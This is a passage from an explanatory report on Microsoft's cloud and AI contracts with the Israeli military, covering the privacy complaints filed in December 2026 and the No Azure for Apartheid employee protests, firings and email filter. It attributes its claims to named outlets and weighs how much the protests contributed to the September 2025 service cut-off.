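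The second review was also narrow. Covington investigated the Guardian's August allegations about phone calls, but the January leak concerned dozens of units and systems, including the air force's target-bank unit and the registry of Palestinians. For most of these, the only public finding is still the "no evidence" statement of May 2025. Most of the business appears to have continued. After the cut-off, Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied other products to the ministry, and Microsoft's 2026 summary lists software, professional services, Azure and AI among them.

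### The letter and complaint of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, the evening before Microsoft's annual shareholder meeting, a coalition of legal and human rights groups sent the company a second warning letter. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) lists the groups' demands: the full factual findings on Unit 8200, an independent investigation of all contracts with the Israeli government that may contribute to serious violations of international law, and an end to any business that might contribute to them. The groups argue that there is a credible basis to conclude that Microsoft's contracts contribute to genocide and war crimes. They also accuse the company of responding to their letter of a year earlier with an "unacceptable lack of urgency and transparency".

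The same day, the campaign group Ekō and the Dutch organisation The Rights Forum asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft under European privacy law. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reported the request, which used documents from a whistleblower inside the company.

Their complaint concerns Al Munasseq, an app Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. Permit holders must confirm their return to the West Bank by sending a selfie with GPS switched on. Amnesty's Security Lab examined the whistleblower's material and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands, according to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*. The groups also say the app's permissions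 could allow round-the-clock tracking, but they don't present such tracking as proven.

In its reply, Microsoft repeated the position it took in its reviews. According to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026), a spokesperson said the company does not monitor customers' workloads, for data protection reasons, but that all customers must follow its terms. The spokesperson promised to answer regulators' questions directly. The Israeli unit that runs the app said it complies fully with national privacy rules.

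Unlike campaigners, a privacy regulator can require Microsoft to answer questions, and for some violations it can fine a company up to 4% of its annual global turnover. Ireland's data protection regulator has received a separate complaint about Al Munasseq, and in early December 2026 it was waiting for Microsoft to answer its questions. Israeli officials were already worried about legal action abroad in 2022, when the Justice Ministry warned that foreign courts might order cloud companies to restrict services to Israel over human rights violations. The ministry also noted that the Netherlands was preparing a law on the subject.

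## The employee protests organised by No Azure for Apartheid

Microsoft workers began organising against the company's contracts with the Israeli military in 2024, before journalists obtained the leaked records. Their campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, is made up of current and former employees, and outside supporters join its protests. Bloomberg called it "a small but persistent revolt" in an August 2025 article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) excerpted.

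### How the campaign began

In the first months of the war, Microsoft employees argued about it mostly on Viva Engage, the company's internal message board. The Guardian's *Microsoft faces growing unrest over role in Israel's war on Gaza* cites a screenshot in which one employee called Palestinians "Killers. Terrorists. Monsters." Another employee complained to the company about posts that called Israel's actions "ethnic cleansing". On 16 November 2023, Microsoft stopped staff from posting in the channel that reached all 400,000 employees and vendors.

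Employees who were worried about Gaza first asked Microsoft to call for a ceasefire, in a petition that more than 1,000 of them signed. In The New Arab's *Ex-Microsoft employees expose company's role in Gaza genocide* (2025), Hossam Nasr, a former software engineer, said that he and a handful of colleagues gave up on appealing to executives' consciences and decided to put pressure on them. They researched Microsoft's business with Israel, and in May 2024 they formally launched the campaign with four demands:

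- end all sales of Azure cloud and AI services to the Israeli military and government;
- disclose all of Microsoft's ties to them, and commission an independent audit of those ties;
- call publicly for a permanent ceasefire;
- protect employees who speak out, and end what the campaign considers discrimination against Arab, Muslim and Palestinian staff and their allies.

By August 2025 the campaign also wanted Microsoft to pay reparations to Palestinians, according to Michigan Public's *Protesters occupy Microsoft office as company reviews its work with Israel's military* (2025). The first demand covers every Azure service that any Israeli government office uses, including services unrelated to combat or surveillance.

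The campaign started with an internal petition. Abdo Mohamed, a data scientist who helped found the group, told The New Arab that someone reported the petition's links on launch day as a top-severity technical fault, a category for problems that affect several regions. Microsoft took the links down. Nasr said the organisers pointed out that company policy required asking a link's owner first, and Microsoft then removed the requirement. Mohamed added that executives ignored the group's questions at staff Q&A sessions, even when colleagues had voted them to the top.

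### The October 2024 vigil

On 24 October 2024 Nasr and Mohamed held a lunchtime vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Microsoft had not authorised the event, and it fired both men by phone late that day. *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that Mohamed, who is Egyptian, had two months to find an employer who would take over his work visa.

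Nasr said that Microsoft had disciplined him before his dismissal by denying him a bonus and a pay rise, barring him from posting on internal platforms and making him take 13 training courses in two weeks. He also said that Stop Antisemitism, a watchdog group that had urged Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to act against him, announced his dismissal more than an hour before the company told him. The group did not immediately explain how it knew.

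In December an employee named Angela Yu resigned in an email to nearly 30,000 colleagues and asked them to sign the petition. She reminded them that Microsoft had cut ties with South Africa over apartheid in 1986.

### What the leaked records added

The reports of January and February 2025 gave the campaign evidence it had lacked. Anna Hattle, an employee of nearly five years, told The Guardian that the reports were "absolutely critical" to organising, because workers who do not know how a customer uses their work have no reason to object. The day after the AP published its figures, an employee posted on Viva Engage to ask senior leaders whether Microsoft had abandoned its human rights statements, and the post was gone by the next morning.

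Nadella was presenting new products at a staff meeting on 24 February when five employees revealed T-shirts that together spelled out "Does Our Code Kill Kids, Satya?" He kept talking while two men led them out. Microsoft said it gives employees many ways to be heard but asks them not to disrupt business (Biesecker, 2025, *Microsoft hit with worker protest over its sale of AI*). It would not say whether it planned to discipline the five employees.

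The protests then became more public. On 20 March a current and a former employee shouted down Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its former chief executive, Steve Ballmer, at a Seattle event. The campaign also worked with the Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions (BDS) movement, which added Microsoft to its boycott list on 3 April. Nasr said the aim was to make the military business cost more than it earned, starting with a boycott of Xbox and other Microsoft gaming products.

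The next day, two employees interrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebration in Redmond. Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer who worked on AI, walked up to the stage while Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, was speaking. She accused the company of selling "AI weapons to the Israeli military" and threw a keffiyeh, a scarf that symbolises support for Palestinians, onto the stage. About two hours later Vaniya Agrawal interrupted a discussion between Nadella, Ballmer and co-founder Bill Gates.

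*Microsoft workers say they've been fired after 50th anniversary protest* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Microsoft fired Aboussad on a video call on 7 April and notified Agrawal by email. Agrawal had already announced her resignation, according to *Two Microsoft workers fired after protests during 50th anniversary events* (O'Brien, 2025), so the company only brought her departure forward.

Aboussad said the AP investigation was her "last straw" because it showed that the military was using AI to target Palestinians. But the protesters sometimes claimed more than the evidence supported. The leaked records show no sale of weapons, and the link to targeting rests on interviews. Agrawal spoke of contracts with "hundreds of Israeli units and bases", probably based on the AP's count of at least 635 subscriptions. One unit can hold several subscriptions, so the number of units may be much smaller.

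The anniversary protest seems to have helped the campaign recruit. One organiser told ScheerPost (2025) that signatures on the workers' petition doubled in the following weeks. By October 2025, petitions had thousands of employee signatures, according to The Nation (2025). Even 4,000 signatories would be only 1% of Microsoft's employees and vendors, although many sympathisers may have been afraid to sign.

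### Build and the email filter

In May 2025 an engineer named Joe Lopez interrupted Nadella's keynote at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers. He shouted that Nadella should show "how Microsoft is killing Palestinians", according to LeadDev, and Microsoft fired him.

On 21 May, during the conference, employees noticed that emails containing certain words were arriving hours late or not at all. Their tests, which The Intercept (2025) reviewed, suggested that the blocked words included "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" and "genocide". Emails that contained "Palestinian" or a misspelled "Palestine", or that mentioned Israel, got through.

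Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, confirmed that the company had taken measures to reduce political emails. He said people had sent several of these emails to tens of thousands of colleagues in the previous days, and that Microsoft had a separate forum for employees who wanted to discuss politics. The campaign called the email filter censorship and retaliation, Fortune (2025) reported.

Microsoft had a legitimate reason to limit mass emails, but filtering by words was a poor way to do it. A limit on the number of recipients would have stopped mass emails on any subject, while the word filter also blocked private messages. Employees told CNBC that the filter even blocked complaints to human resources, a channel Microsoft would presumably want worried employees to use (*Microsoft employees say emails with 'Gaza,' 'Palestine,' or 'genocide' won't send*, 2025).

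In June another engineer, Shalaby, resigned in a company-wide email that criticised the contracts, according to The Siasat Daily's *Egyptian engineer resigns from Microsoft to protest firm's role in Gaza crisis*.

### The encampment and the sit-in

The largest confrontations came in August 2025, after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing Palestinian phone calls on Azure. On 19 August about 35 protesters put up tents in a plaza on the Redmond campus, declared it a "Liberated Zone" and set out a table for negotiations with Microsoft's executives. GeekWire reported that they left after just over an hour, when police threatened to arrest them for trespassing. A Microsoft employee watching said he sympathised with the message but that the protest "isn't going to change anything".

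About 30 masked protesters returned the next day on bicycles. They built a barricade with tents and tables from an employee farmers' market, according to KUOW's *Protesters occupy Microsoft HQ, demand it cut ties with Israeli military* (2025), and poured red paint over a Microsoft sign. Police first reported 18 arrests on charges including trespassing, malicious mischief and resisting arrest, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft employee protests lead to 18 arrests* (2025). The total later rose to 20.

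Microsoft said that only one of the 20 was a current employee and three were former employees, and that some of the others carried fake company badges. The protesters accused the police of brutality. Nasr, one of those arrested, said that officers tackled him violently and that he hurt his shoulder in a police vehicle. Police confirmed firing pepper balls, and GeekWire reporters saw large welts on one protester's back.

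The arrest figures support Microsoft's argument that the protest did not represent its workforce, but they probably understate support among employees. Several employees who were watching told KUOW that they agreed with the protesters but feared for their jobs, at a time when Microsoft was regularly laying people off. The dismissals also meant that some of the campaign's most active members no longer worked at Microsoft.

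On 26 August seven people occupied Smith's office and livestreamed the sit-in until police removed them. Two of them, Hattle and Riki Fameli, worked for Microsoft. At a press conference that afternoon, Smith said the group had blocked people from entering and hidden phones under the furniture as crude listening devices, according to GeekWire. The group told GeekWire that the sit-in was nonviolent and that the phones had fallen out of their pockets during the arrests.

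Microsoft fired Hattle and Fameli the next day by voicemail. On 28 August the campaign announced that the company had also fired Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan, who had taken part in the encampments, as The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel* reported.

### Discipline or retaliation

Microsoft ended the employment of nine protesters in ten months, including Agrawal. The table sets its explanations beside the workers' accounts.

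| Workers | Microsoft's explanation | The workers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and Nasr, October 2024 | "Internal policy", without details | The vigil was like charity events that Microsoft allows; Nasr says the company had been trying to get rid of him |
| Aboussad and Agrawal, April 2025 | Protests must not disrupt business | Agrawal says leaders ignored or deleted employees' earlier questions |
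| Lopez, May 2025 | The AP reports the dismissal together with his interruption of Nadella, but no fuller explanation | The campaign accused Microsoft of retaliation that week |
| Hattle and Fameli, August 2025 | "Serious breaches" of policy and the code of conduct in a "break-in" | The sit-in was nonviolent |
| Jaradat and Shan, August 2025 | Breaches of policy, and protests that created safety concerns | Shan says he had a duty to speak up for people who could not |

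TechCentral's *'No Azure for Apartheid' sparks tensions inside Microsoft* quotes Microsoft's reason for firing Hattle and Fameli, and StratNews Global's *Microsoft Terminates Four Employees Over On-Site Protests Against Israel Ties* reports the concern about safety.

The argument that Microsoft retaliated against employees is strongest for the vigil. It took place at lunchtime, Nasr described it as the least confrontational option, and Microsoft had already punished him for earlier activism. Microsoft refused to give details, so its side is hard to assess. The argument is much weaker for the sit-in, because few employers would keep someone who occupied an executive's office, whatever the cause.

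The complaint about internal channels has some independent support, since reporters saw screenshots of employees' questions and learned that Microsoft had removed at least one post. Bloomberg also reported that the company asked the FBI for help tracking the protests and deleted internal posts about them. Microsoft did have to manage a bitter argument among its staff, some of whom said that colleagues who supported Palestinians made them feel unsafe. That could justify moderating insults, but it is a poor reason to close a discussion about whether a contract complies with the company's human rights policy.

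### Protests after the cut-off

The campaign continued after Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, because most of the contracts remained in place. In October, Scott Sutfin-Glowski, a principal software engineer, resigned after 13 years in an email to thousands of colleagues, according to *Microsoft Engineer Quits After 13 Years* (Mukesh, 2025).

The campaign protested at Build again on 2 and 3 June 2026. *Workers Protest Microsoft's Build Conference for Third Year in a Row* (Arab Daily News, 2026) describes disruptions "on land, sea, and air", but it reads like the campaign's own press release and is weak evidence of how many people took part.

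Later that month the campaign helped a data centre technician near Milan to resign publicly. The technician, who gave only the name Nour for safety reasons, had spent almost two years looking after power, cooling and security systems. Domani's *La protesta pro Gaza di un lavoratore Microsoft* reported that on 26 June, his last day, he sent colleagues an email with the subject line "Close the mass surveillance centres". The email reached thousands of people across Europe.

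According to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026), Nour wrote that Microsoft had stored 11,500 terabytes of intercepted Palestinian calls in the Netherlands, although the reported figure covered Israeli military data in general.

In August 2026, a year after the encampment, organisers again called on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military. Nasr told KIRO 7 that the cut-off was "validation that direct action works, that escalation works" (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

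### Did the protests cause the cut-off?

Supporters of the campaign also give it much of the credit. Progressive International (2025) republished the article from The Nation under a headline saying that workers helped halt a major contract with the Israeli military. That overstates what happened, since Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions and kept supplying the ministry. The Real News Network argues more modestly that both the reporting and the protests pressured the company.

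Microsoft announced the Covington review on 15 August 2025, nine days after the Guardian's report, four days before the encampment and 11 days before the sit-in. The August protests are therefore unlikely to have set off the investigation. Both took place before the cut-off on 25 September, so they could still have affected how quickly Microsoft acted or how openly it announced the result.

Earlier protests are harder to rule out as a cause of the cut-off. The campaign had been active for 15 months when the Guardian's report appeared, and in that time Microsoft carried out one review, found no breach and announced no cuts. The Guardian's more precise allegation was new in August, and the cut-off matched it closely. The cut-off affected one unit, whereas the campaign wanted Microsoft to end all its Azure business with the Israeli state.

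In his message to staff about the decision, Smith thanked the Guardian and did not mention the protests. His silence is only weak evidence that they made no difference, because Microsoft had just fired four protesters and was unlikely to want to encourage more by giving them credit. Smith told employees, "I know many of you care about this topic", and he had discussed Microsoft's work in Israel at a recent staff meeting. The campaign had done much to make the contracts an issue for the workforce, and management evidently saw them as one.

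Most likely, the reporting gave Microsoft grounds to act, and the protests made it harder for the company to do nothing. Nobody can measure the protests' effect from public evidence, because there was no comparable period in which Microsoft faced such precise allegations without protests. The Guardian's sources included people from Microsoft, and the campaign might have encouraged them to talk, but this is speculation.

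The campaign may have had a clearer influence on how employees can raise concerns. Workers had complained since 2024 that managers ignored or shut down their questions, and the anonymous reporting channel in Microsoft's June 2026 summary addresses that complaint. Microsoft may also have created the channel partly because of the doubts about its Israeli subsidiary. The channel gives employees no say over what Microsoft does with their reports.
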